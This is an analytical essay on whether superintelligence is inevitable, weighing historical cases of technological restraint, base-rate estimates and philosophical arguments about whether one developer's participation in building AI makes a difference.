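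One way the claim could weaken opposition is that people may start to like whatever they expect to get. The psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this in experiments published in 2002. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave people different impressions of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, and asked how desirable each presidency would be. Committed Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency more favourably when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People without strong feelings about the parties didn't show the same shift.

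If this carries over to AI, telling opponents that superintelligence is inevitable might make them dislike it less, which would tend to raise f. The people who shifted were the ones who cared, so strong feelings about AI may not prevent the same shift.

Kristin Laurin's field studies, published in 2018, suggest that expectation has a smaller effect than this might imply. She compared people's opinions just before and just after a change they already knew was coming. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it took effect, Ontarians did the same with a ban on smoking in certain places, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his inauguration than just before it. Learning that the change would happen can't explain the extra acceptance, because people already knew, so living under it seems to matter as well.

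These studies measured stated attitudes, and someone who has warmed slightly to a policy may still vote against it. The bans and the inauguration also had dates and legal force, unlike superintelligence, so they can't show how steep f is for AI. But if Laurin's pattern holds for AI too, talk of inevitability will reduce public opposition less than the arrival of the systems will. Campaigners would then do better to seek restrictions before a technology is in use than after people have started getting used to it.

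## Checking the claim against earlier technologies

Nobody can rerun the 2020s with fewer believers in superintelligence to see whether it still arrives, so the closest evidence is the record of earlier technologies that people thought were unstoppable. One can estimate a probability from that record by choosing a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and counting how often the predicted outcome happened. If experts called ten technologies inevitable and six of them arrived, 60 per cent is a sensible starting point for the eleventh, which one can then adjust for whatever makes the eleventh unusual.

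That figure depends on which cases are chosen, preferably before checking how they turned out, and on how "arrived" is defined. Supersonic airliners arrived if it is enough that passengers could buy tickets, but not if they had to replace ordinary jets, as their promoters expected.

### Inventions that came twice

The best evidence for inevitability is that people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues give several examples. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method still used to produce the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both seem to have run their first jet engines in the spring of 1937. Merton concluded that independent multiple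 discovery is "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one", and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. In a more recent case, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

This is strong evidence that individual inventors are dispensable, and so it supports individual unavoidability. If Bell had never lived, Americans would still have had telephones. The case is much weaker evidence about what people could prevent together, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone, and Bell and Gray both worked in a country with telegraph lines, a patent office and eager investors.

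A list of inventions that two people made independently also leaves out inventions that came late. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody opposed the shuttle or the drug in those years, but the right people didn't think to work on them.

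Barnett and colleagues' other evidence is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met the Aztecs, whose ancestors had been out of contact with his own for over ten thousand years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

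Drago replies with the example of the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, and the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. He also mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC for tracking the heavens, which nobody matched for well over a thousand years.

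Both sides have a point because they describe different time spans. Convergence over ten thousand years is decent evidence that a broad capability will eventually appear. But people in the Old World used wheeled vehicles thousands of years before Cortés sailed, so "roughly the same order" allows gaps far longer than those that matter to people now planning for AI. Convergence also tends to determine a technology's purpose but not its form. Household refrigerators would probably have been developed anyway, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), they run on electric motors rather than gas because the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought.

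### Controls that failed

People have also tried and failed to hold technologies back. Barnett and colleagues describe three attempts. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used licences and censorship against the printing press, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for officials. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

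These governments were trying to stop the spread of something that already existed, which is harder than preventing its invention. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* explains that once somebody has made a technology work, everyone can see the benefits and others can copy the designs and skills. Inventing it takes money, educated people, legal security and some hope of profit, and relatively few countries have all of these. A ban on building superintelligence would aim to prevent an invention, so the three failures are a poor guide to whether it would work. They are a better guide to what would happen after the first superintelligence existed, or to attempts to keep today's models out of circulation.

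In each case, the item that had to cross the border was also small. A smuggler could carry drawings of a spinning machine, and anybody could send encryption software over a telephone line. A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, but training one requires a data centre, which people can't copy like a file.

### Forecasts that missed

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026, fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970.

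Kennedy's forecast was conditional. He said "unless we are successful", and he was using the warning to argue for a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The warning may have helped to prevent what it described, so it is unfair to treat it as a failed prediction, as commentators sometimes do.

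Many industrial countries could have built a nuclear bomb, so physics doesn't explain why so few did. Maas estimates that governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most of those governments gave up. Agreements seem to be much of the reason, along with American protection, which gave allies such as West Germany and Japan a substitute for bombs of their own. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

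The US Atomic Energy Commission made a much worse forecast, and attached no condition that would excuse the error. Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that in 1972 the Commission expected the country to have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts the actual figure at 98 gigawatts, so even the low end of the forecast was more than eight times the actual figure.

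The reactors worked, and by 1992 they were running better than ever, but none of those that American utilities ordered after 1973 had been built. Gielecki and Hewlett, two government economists writing in 1994, blame slower growth in demand for electricity, rising operating costs, unsolved waste disposal, complicated regulation and the loss of the near-guarantee that utilities could recover their building costs from customers. Barnett and colleagues stress that coal and gas were available as substitutes. Cost and law are hard to separate, though. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight, and adds that building fewer plants gave builders fewer chances to learn how to do it cheaply.

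The supersonic airliner is the closest of these cases to the present argument about AI, because its backers used nearly the same words. Kennedy committed the government to an American one in 1963. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history written soon after the project ended, reports that people in the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force generally believed the plane was the "next inevitable advance in commercial aviation". Britain and France were already building Concorde, and officials feared that a foreign plane would take the market. They seemed to realise that the technology was premature but felt there was "no way to escape the logic of international competition".

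The sales forecasts were just as confident. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* cites a Federal Aviation Administration fact sheet that projected 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990, but nobody built one. A letter in Flight International recalls that the usual prediction for Concorde was 200 to 300. In December 1971 Sir George Edwards, the chairman of its British manufacturer, said the world could well need 1,500 Concordes and later versions by the end of the century. Fourteen Concordes entered service. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* gives total production as 20 Concordes and 17 of their Soviet rival, the Tu-144.

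Supersonic flight was physically possible, but it used so much fuel that the planes could hardly cover their costs. One engineer told Congress that the American design would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747, its obvious subsonic substitute. The design's weight also grew from a planned 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which made its sonic boom louder. When the government tested milder booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, eight times a day for five months, more than 15,000 people complained. William Shurcliff, a physicist working from home in the evenings, organised a league against the boom in 1967. The Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the project in December 1970, and Congress ended it the following year. A federal rule then banned commercial sonic booms over land.

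*The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress stopped the American plane mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the plane's poor economics settled the matter. Cost would probably have ended the project within a few years anyway. The rivals did go ahead, as officials had warned, but they lost a fortune, so the competition mattered less than the officials had thought.

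A later forecast avoided this kind of embarrassment by attaching a condition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* estimated sales of about 400 supersonic airliners if someone could develop one that was economic and environmentally acceptable between 1990 and 2010. Nobody did, so the estimate was never tested.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result | What made the main difference |
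|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s, unless diplomacy succeeded | Kennedy, 1963 | 9 in 2026 | Agreements and alliances |
| 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear power by 2000 | Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 98 gigawatts | Cost, partly due to regulation; slower demand; substitutes |
| 500 US supersonic airliners by 1990 | Federal Aviation Administration, around 1970 | None | Cost, noise and a vote in Congress |
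| 1,500 Concordes and later versions by 2000 | Edwards, 1971 | 14 in service | Cost, cheaper subsonic jets and limits on flying over land |

### Human cloning

Human cloning is a clearer case of restraint, because nobody is known to have done it. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, so cloning a human is probably physically possible. Grace thinks cloning and genetic modification would make countries more competitive, and notes that countries have barely pursued them, without an explicit agreement to hold back. A scientist in China went to prison after editing the genes of babies.

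Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample but think it proves little. A cloned genius would spend twenty years growing up, and a country would need many of them to gain a competitive advantage, so the benefit would take decades or even centuries to appear. Only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

This reply is reasonable. Law and moral disgust have stopped human cloning so far, but there has been little demand for it. Few people want a clone, and those who can't have children in the usual way have less controversial options. Cloning shows that a ban can hold in many countries without a binding treaty, at least when breaking it brings no quick reward.

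### What the surveys of restraint found

Maas and AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, have both looked for other technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. Maas wrote that his list had reached about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which needed much more analysis. The cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

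The reasons vary. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Political infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Maas thinks that worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He says electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the limits of the batteries of the time must also have contributed.

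In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of his essay for an online forum, Maas calls the work an initial primer and says it doesn't show that restraint over AI would be easy or wise. He concludes only that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint.

AI Impacts used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers collected ideas by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they investigated and a longer set, including airships and fracking, that they had merely found plausible.

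The first of the three is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, which some countries have given up, losing billions of dollars and perhaps thousands of lives a year. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several.

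Social norms did much to hold back the technology in all three cases, especially where regulators enforced them. AI Impacts also noticed that regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for blocking something good. Small scientific communities had a lot of influence, which can either restrain research or encourage it. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

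AI Impacts itself says the biggest weakness is that it isn't clear who could have profited from the gains. A vaccine maker would not have earned trillions of dollars by being a month faster. AI companies can charge for what they make, so their temptation is easier to see.

Grace's own list is looser still. It names about ten areas, from recreational drugs to geoengineering, where she guesses that caution or ethics has drastically slowed something valuable. One is a strep A vaccine. American regulators kept it out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These lists are good evidence that people can pass up valuable technologies, but they can't show how common restraint is, since they include only cases of restraint.

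### Forgotten technologies and late ones

People also remember the technologies that arrived better than the ones that didn't. The hydrogen bomb, for example, is much better known than the nuclear-powered aircraft. Suppose experts called 100 technologies inevitable, and 60 arrived and 40 didn't. If historians remembered 90 per cent of the arrivals and 25 per cent of the failures, they would know of 54 arrivals and ten failures. They would conclude that 84 per cent of such predictions come true, when the real figure is 60 per cent. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by how the cases reached the person counting them.

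Maas describes a second distortion. When a government drops a technology because of its risks, people later assume that the technology could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it, so they overlook the restraint.

Another selection effect favours the opposing view, that restraint works, because a technology that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive. Suppose that each of 100 technologies has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year until it does. After 30 years, about 55 would not have arrived, and a researcher might list them as successes for restraint. After 200 years, only about two would be left. Human cloning has had only one generation to arrive, and several companies are now trying to bring back supersonic passenger flight.

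Two of Maas's own examples are a reason for caution, because in 1995 they would have looked like paths people had left untaken, but by 2026 they look like delays. He suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because early money, attention and hardware went to a rival approach. He also lists the American military's ten-year programme to build "machines that think", which it cut in the early 1990s.

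### Whether the claim about decisive advantages can fail

Nearly all of these cases are consistent with Barnett and colleagues' rule, because it covers only technologies that have quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. Nuclear power had substitutes, cloning is slow, and the supersonic airliner was a bad business.

Drago calls this claim unfalsifiable. He notes that Mechanize first says technologies in general emerge soon after they become possible, then narrows the claim to those with a decisive advantage. Whether people build a technology then determines whether its advantage counts as decisive, so no evidence could count against the claim. He says Mechanize gets around the Moon landings by treating the Apollo programme as useless, but he argues that its strategic benefits were large at the time.

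Drago is right about the danger, but the claim can be tested fairly by using experts' estimates of the advantage from before the result was known. It would count against Barnett and colleagues if every country able to build a technology had declined to do so for several decades, even though experts had agreed that it was feasible, would quickly bring its owner an enormous gain, and had no substitute.

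Nuclear weapons easily pass the first part of this test, since Barnett and colleagues themselves call them orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives. Most governments that considered building them didn't. This refutes the idea that everyone must adopt a decisive technology, but not that someone will, since nine states have the bomb.

Geoengineering could be a stronger counterexample. By AI Impacts' figures, a country that received just 1 per cent of the benefits would gain $10 billion to $100 billion a year, so it could pay the whole cost itself and at worst break even, yet no country has tried. But these benefits are estimated for the middle of the century, when warming will do more damage, so the gain isn't quick yet. If the benefits are that large in 2060 and countries are still refusing to use geoengineering, Barnett and colleagues' rule will be hard to defend.

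Covid challenge trials are closer to a counterexample. Their benefit would have come within months, and a government could have captured much of it by reopening its economy sooner. Ordinary trials were a substitute, but a slower one when each week of delay did serious harm. The choice not to rely on challenge trials seems to be real evidence against the view that societies always take a large, quick advantage. But it is only one case, and a month's lead in vaccination wouldn't let one country conquer another.

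For AI, the test would be an agreement between America and China not to build superintelligence. The rule would have failed if both kept to the agreement for, say, twenty years while their experts still thought they could build superintelligence safely enough to profit from it. If they stopped because they had decided superintelligence would kill its makers, the rule would still hold, since such a machine gives nobody an advantage. Grace makes the related point that there is no economic pressure to build something its makers expect to be terrible for themselves, though they might still build it by mistake.

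### What can be built and what people will allow

The failed forecasts mixed two questions. Engineers in 1963 were right that somebody could build a supersonic airliner, and the Atomic Energy Commission was right that reactors could power cities. They went wrong about what customers would pay for and what voters and officials would put up with. So the chance that a technology exists by some year is best split in two:

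P(exists) = P(someone can build it) × P(someone goes ahead, given that they can).

The recent record of AI forecasts bears mostly on the first factor, where it supports those who believe in inevitability. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

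Todd's results also include some evidence about demand. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by his count they had reached $100 billion by July. No supersonic airliner ever had comparable demand. These misses give anyone who doubts that superintelligence is technically possible within ten years a good reason to raise their estimate.

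But forecasts that have been too low can lead to one that is far too high. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission expected 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. Orders then rose rapidly, and utilities planned 30 new plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967. Looking back on that year, the magazine Resources noted that the Commission had consistently raised its long-range projection. Five years later, the Commission had learned from its earlier caution and issued its forecast of up to 1,500 gigawatts, just before conditions changed.

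AI could go the same way if the public turns against it, and the first 18 months of a boom are a poor guide to whether that will happen. Todd scored what models could do and what people paid for them, so his results can't show what a government would do after a serious accident.

### A worked estimate

We can see how much the choice of reference class matters by looking at nine technologies that governments, professions or the public seriously tried to restrict. For superintelligence, what matters is whether anybody went ahead, because one builder is enough to create it. Full automation requires machines to spread through the whole economy, so the important question there is whether most of those who could use the technology did so.

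| Technology | Did anyone go ahead? | Did most who could? |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Yes | Yes |
| Industrial machinery | Yes | Yes |
| Strong encryption | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | No |
| Covid challenge trials | No (too late to speed up the first vaccines) | No |
| Human cloning | No | No |
| Geoengineering | No | No |

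With so few cases, the raw proportions are too extreme. Four successes out of four, for example, would give a probability of 1. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If *s* of *n* technologies went ahead, the estimate for the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Six of the nine went ahead somewhere, which gives 7/11, or 64 per cent. Three spread widely, which gives 4/11, or 36 per cent.

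Different people would pick different cases from this table. Barnett and colleagues would keep the first four, which they use as examples of failed control. Someone who trusted only AI Impacts' investigations would keep nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering.

| Reference class | Someone goes ahead | Most who can, do |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues' four examples | 83% | 67% |
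| All nine | 64% | 36% |
| AI Impacts' three investigated cases | 40% | 20% |

The percentage for superintelligence doubles from the bottom row to the top, without any new information about AI. People on each side of the argument chose most of these cases to support their own position, so nobody should read the percentages as forecasts. A government that wants to know whether a particular rival will go ahead needs a different set of cases, such as the states that tried to get nuclear weapons or considered it. Nine of those 31 to 38 or so states have them, about a quarter.

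Some facts about AI support the top row. Maas observes that countries and companies found it easier to drop a technology when any payoff was distant and uncertain, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI, and the first is now plainly absent, since AI has a hundred billion dollars in sales. AI Impacts adds that inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. On the other hand, Barnett and colleagues' first three examples concern the spread of existing technologies, and frontier AI depends on a few enormous and expensive sites.

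*Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the steam engine are a flawed reference class for restraining AI, even though they also changed the whole economy. This seems right if the proposal is to ban only the most powerful AI systems, which would be like forbidding one kind of power station rather than giving up electricity.

The figures so far assume that somebody makes a serious attempt at restriction, which may not happen. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that superintelligence will be technically possible by the end of 2036, a 50 per cent chance of a serious attempt to stop it, and no doubt that somebody will build it without such an attempt. Using all nine cases, the chance that it exists by then is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.64), or about 74 per cent. Using Barnett and colleagues' class, it is about 82 per cent, and using AI Impacts'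 class, about 63 per cent. If an attempt were certain, those last two figures would be 75 and 36 per cent. The probability of an attempt therefore matters about as much as the choice of class, and it is the only number in the calculation that campaigners and governments can change directly.

None of these figures is close to the 99 per cent that "inevitable" suggests. Laplace's rule would give 99 per cent if people had seriously tried to stop 98 comparable technologies and all 98 had gone ahead.

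## Estimating what one participant changes

A government weighing a ban can ask how often bans have worked. An engineer with a job offer from an AI company, or a company deciding whether to train its next model, faces the narrower question of what their own participation would change. They usually answer that if they don't build it, someone else will. That may well be true, but it covers only part of what a participant changes, and people who say it seldom try to work out the rest.

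### Whether, when and who

A participant's effect is the difference between what would happen if they acted and what would happen if they didn't, a rule given in *What Does Make a Difference?*, a short online post. Someone who looks only at the results of their own work will take credit, or blame, for things that would have happened anyway. *Replaceability* is the degree to which others would do what a participant leaves undone.

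An AI developer's work may change whether the outcome ever happens, when it happens, and who brings it about, which affects its form. The claim that someone else will bring it about anyway concerns only whether it happens. AI companies are also unlikely to be as interchangeable as the two people with buttons in Kment's example.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers are trying to build superintelligence, and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail in a given year is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.41. The expected wait is 1/0.41, or 2.44 years. If one developer leaves and nothing else changes, the chance that the other four all fail is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the expected wait becomes 2.91 years.

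A participant who leaves doesn't change whether superintelligence arrives, because somebody else is still certain to build it eventually. But leaving delays its arrival by nearly six months and gives up a one-in-five chance of being first.

Each developer who joins a crowded field makes less difference than the one before. With two developers, the expected wait for superintelligence is 5.26 years. A third cuts it to 3.69, a fourth to 2.91 and a fifth to 2.44. If the last three all joined because they believed superintelligence was coming anyway, the fifth could truthfully say that she brought it forward by less than six months, but the three together brought it forward by almost three years.

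The calculation assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently. One departure matters less if all five are waiting for the same new generation of chips, and more if the developer that leaves was showing the others what works.

### Where the staff and money go

When a company shuts down, rivals will hire some of its engineers and rent some of its chips, and investors will put their money elsewhere. An estimate can allow for this by measuring effort in units of one developer, so that the chance of everyone failing in a year is 0.9 raised to the total effort. If rivals absorb half of what the company had, the total falls from 5 to 4.5 rather than to 4.

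| Share of the leaver's effort that rivals absorb | Expected wait | Delay from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 years | 5.6 months |
| Half | 2.65 years | 2.5 months |
| 80 per cent | 2.52 years | 4 weeks |
| All | 2.44 years | None |

If a company leaves and its staff get 10 per cent more done at their new employers, perhaps because they have more chips, superintelligence arrives about two weeks sooner than if the company had stayed.

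Which row is realistic depends on what the field is short of, which doesn't seem to be money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's October 2026 share prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. With chips that scarce, rivals would presumably take over nearly all of Anthropic's computing if it closed, once the contracts had changed hands.

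Drago argues that people are harder to replace than chips. He says AI is shorter of talent than any other field in recent memory and that money doesn't reliably turn into output. His evidence, Meta's billion-dollar offer, is thin, and running a startup gives him reasons to want talented people to think they have a choice. A huge offer also reflects a researcher's value to one company racing against others, which can be far more than the researcher adds to the speed of the whole field. And when Meta hires someone from a rival, that person's effort stays in the field.

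AI now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies, which probably makes an ordinary engineer easier to replace. It might make the few people who decide which experiments to run harder to replace, at least until AI makes those decisions too.

### Harms too small to notice

An individual employee can change the timing only slightly. If one of the five developers has 1,000 equally productive researchers and one of them resigns without being replaced, the expected delay is a little over three hours. But three hours for eight billion people adds up to about three million years of human life, so the total effect is still very large if those hours are much better or worse without superintelligence.

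In his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", the philosopher Jonathan Glover separates the excuse that my act makes little difference from the excuse that it makes none. The first is sometimes just an illusion of scale. World hunger is so vast that feeding one person feels pointless, though in any other setting people think saving a life is important.

Other effects really are tiny, and for these Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An *absolute threshold* is a sharp line between two results, as in an election. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't take a candidate across that line doesn't change who wins. A *discrimination threshold* is a limit on what people can perceive. Someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices,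 but the harm is real, and it grows with every extra heater.

Glover thinks harms of the second kind obey a *principle of divisibility*: if a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. To see what happens without this principle, imagine a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

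The date of superintelligence can shift by small amounts, so an engineer can't dismiss her three-hour effect on it merely because it is imperceptible. Whether a particular project goes ahead may instead depend on a threshold, as an election does, because a team may need some minimum number of specialists. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that uncertainty about where such a threshold falls restores much of an individual's expected influence. If every fiftieth resignation forces a company to cancel a project, and nobody knows the count, each resignation has a 1 in 50 chance of cancelling one, so on average it stops a fiftieth of a project.

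Mark Budolfson's objection to arguments like Kagan's is that real supply chains have slack, so one person's chance of changing the outcome can be far lower than the simple average implies. An AI company with a long queue of good applicants has plenty of slack. Julia Nefsky makes the more basic objection that in cases like the beans there may be no single act that makes a perceptible difference, so nobody has even a small chance of performing one. Glover's principle covers those cases, but only for someone who accepts that imperceptible harms count.

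In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed Glover's bandits and also considered two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. Each gunman can say the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, and that the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If each of the five developers would succeed alone, that group contains all five. None of them can then use the other four as an excuse, but the principle is little help to a developer deciding what to do when it knows the others won't stop.

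### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover's main case is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks people who judge acts by their consequences will find this argument hard to answer. He also notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same defence, since there are always other candidates.

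Glover rejects the common first reply, "What if everyone did that?" David Lyons had argued that this question is fair only if it includes every relevant fact about the act, and one relevant fact here is that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist took the job whenever a replacement was waiting, and the answer is again that refusing changes nothing. Versions of the question that leave out what other people will do can lead to terrible decisions. A country in a balance of nuclear terror might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and be destroyed. Likewise, an AI company can't justify closing just by observing that the world would be safer if all AI companies closed.

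Glover prefers to look at side effects, which the phrase "someone else will" leaves out. A scientist who turns down a weapons research job can look for more useful work, whereas the next applicant may not care whether his research is useful. Taking the job would slightly raise the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and refusing on principle would lower it. If he refuses, he can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine that kind of dishonesty to one part of life.

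Glover grants that these side effects may not outweigh the reasons for accepting a job, as in his example of a scientist with no reputation, a large family and no other prospect of work. A refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell would matter far more.

Speaking out publicly can also matter when almost nobody has heard of the speaker. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of caring more about beating rivals than about safety. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. By the arithmetic above, the loss of his labour should have delayed AI by a few hours at most, so nearly all of his effect must have come from what he said when he resigned.

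It is hard to tell how large that effect was. The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown within days of his post, which also drew attention. People also remember this resignation because the post spread, while most resignations go unnoticed. Glover used the term "spirals" for the rare cases that grow, like a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying makes the next more likely to stop. An engineer thinking of resigning should allow for a small chance of starting one, but shouldn't count on it.

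### One's own part

All of this is still a way of judging a decision by its consequences. Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that this leaves something out, using an example very similar to Glover's. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older man replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to someone without scruples who will push the work along faster.

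George's replacement would be worse, so someone who looks only at results should tell him to take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and that a theory on which it is *obviously* right has missed something. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, as opposed to what other people do if we don't stop them. If George has to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would have better results, his actions no longer express what he cares about, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

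Williams didn't think integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, a captain will have all twenty shot. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

An engineer who thinks superintelligence will be a disaster can therefore refuse to build it without first showing that her refusal would delay it. But if her replacement would be more dangerous, the people harmed as a result could fairly ask why her integrity mattered more than their safety. Integrity may also require someone to take the job, if their deepest commitment is to reducing AI's risks. Before Anthropic existed, Amodei worried about whether to work on AI at all, and decided that its risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Williams gives those who refuse to build AI a good answer to the charge that refusing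 is futile, but not much of a case against people like Amodei.

### When other developers reason the same way

So far we have assumed that one participant makes a decision while the rest carry on as before. In practice, the heads of AI companies read the same research, hire from the same pool and face similar incentives, so they may well reach the same decision for the same reasons.

Suppose five founders are each deciding privately whether to build superintelligence, and one builder is enough to produce it. One founder thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other four are reasoning just as she is and will do whatever she does, and a 70 per cent chance that they will build regardless. She counts superintelligence as a loss of 100, and she would gain 10 from building.

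If she treats her own choice as evidence, as evidential decision theory recommends, she should abstain. Building is worth −100 + 10 = −90, while abstaining is worth 0.7 × (−100) = −70, because there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody builds if she abstains.

A causal decision theorist objects that her choice, made in private, has no influence on theirs. Abstaining would be evidence that the other four will abstain, but it wouldn't cause them to. She needs her credence that they will abstain regardless of what she does. Suppose she started 90 per cent sure that she would build. The others then all abstain only if they think as she does and that reasoning leads to abstaining, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. Abstaining is worth 0.97 × (−100) = −97, so she should build.

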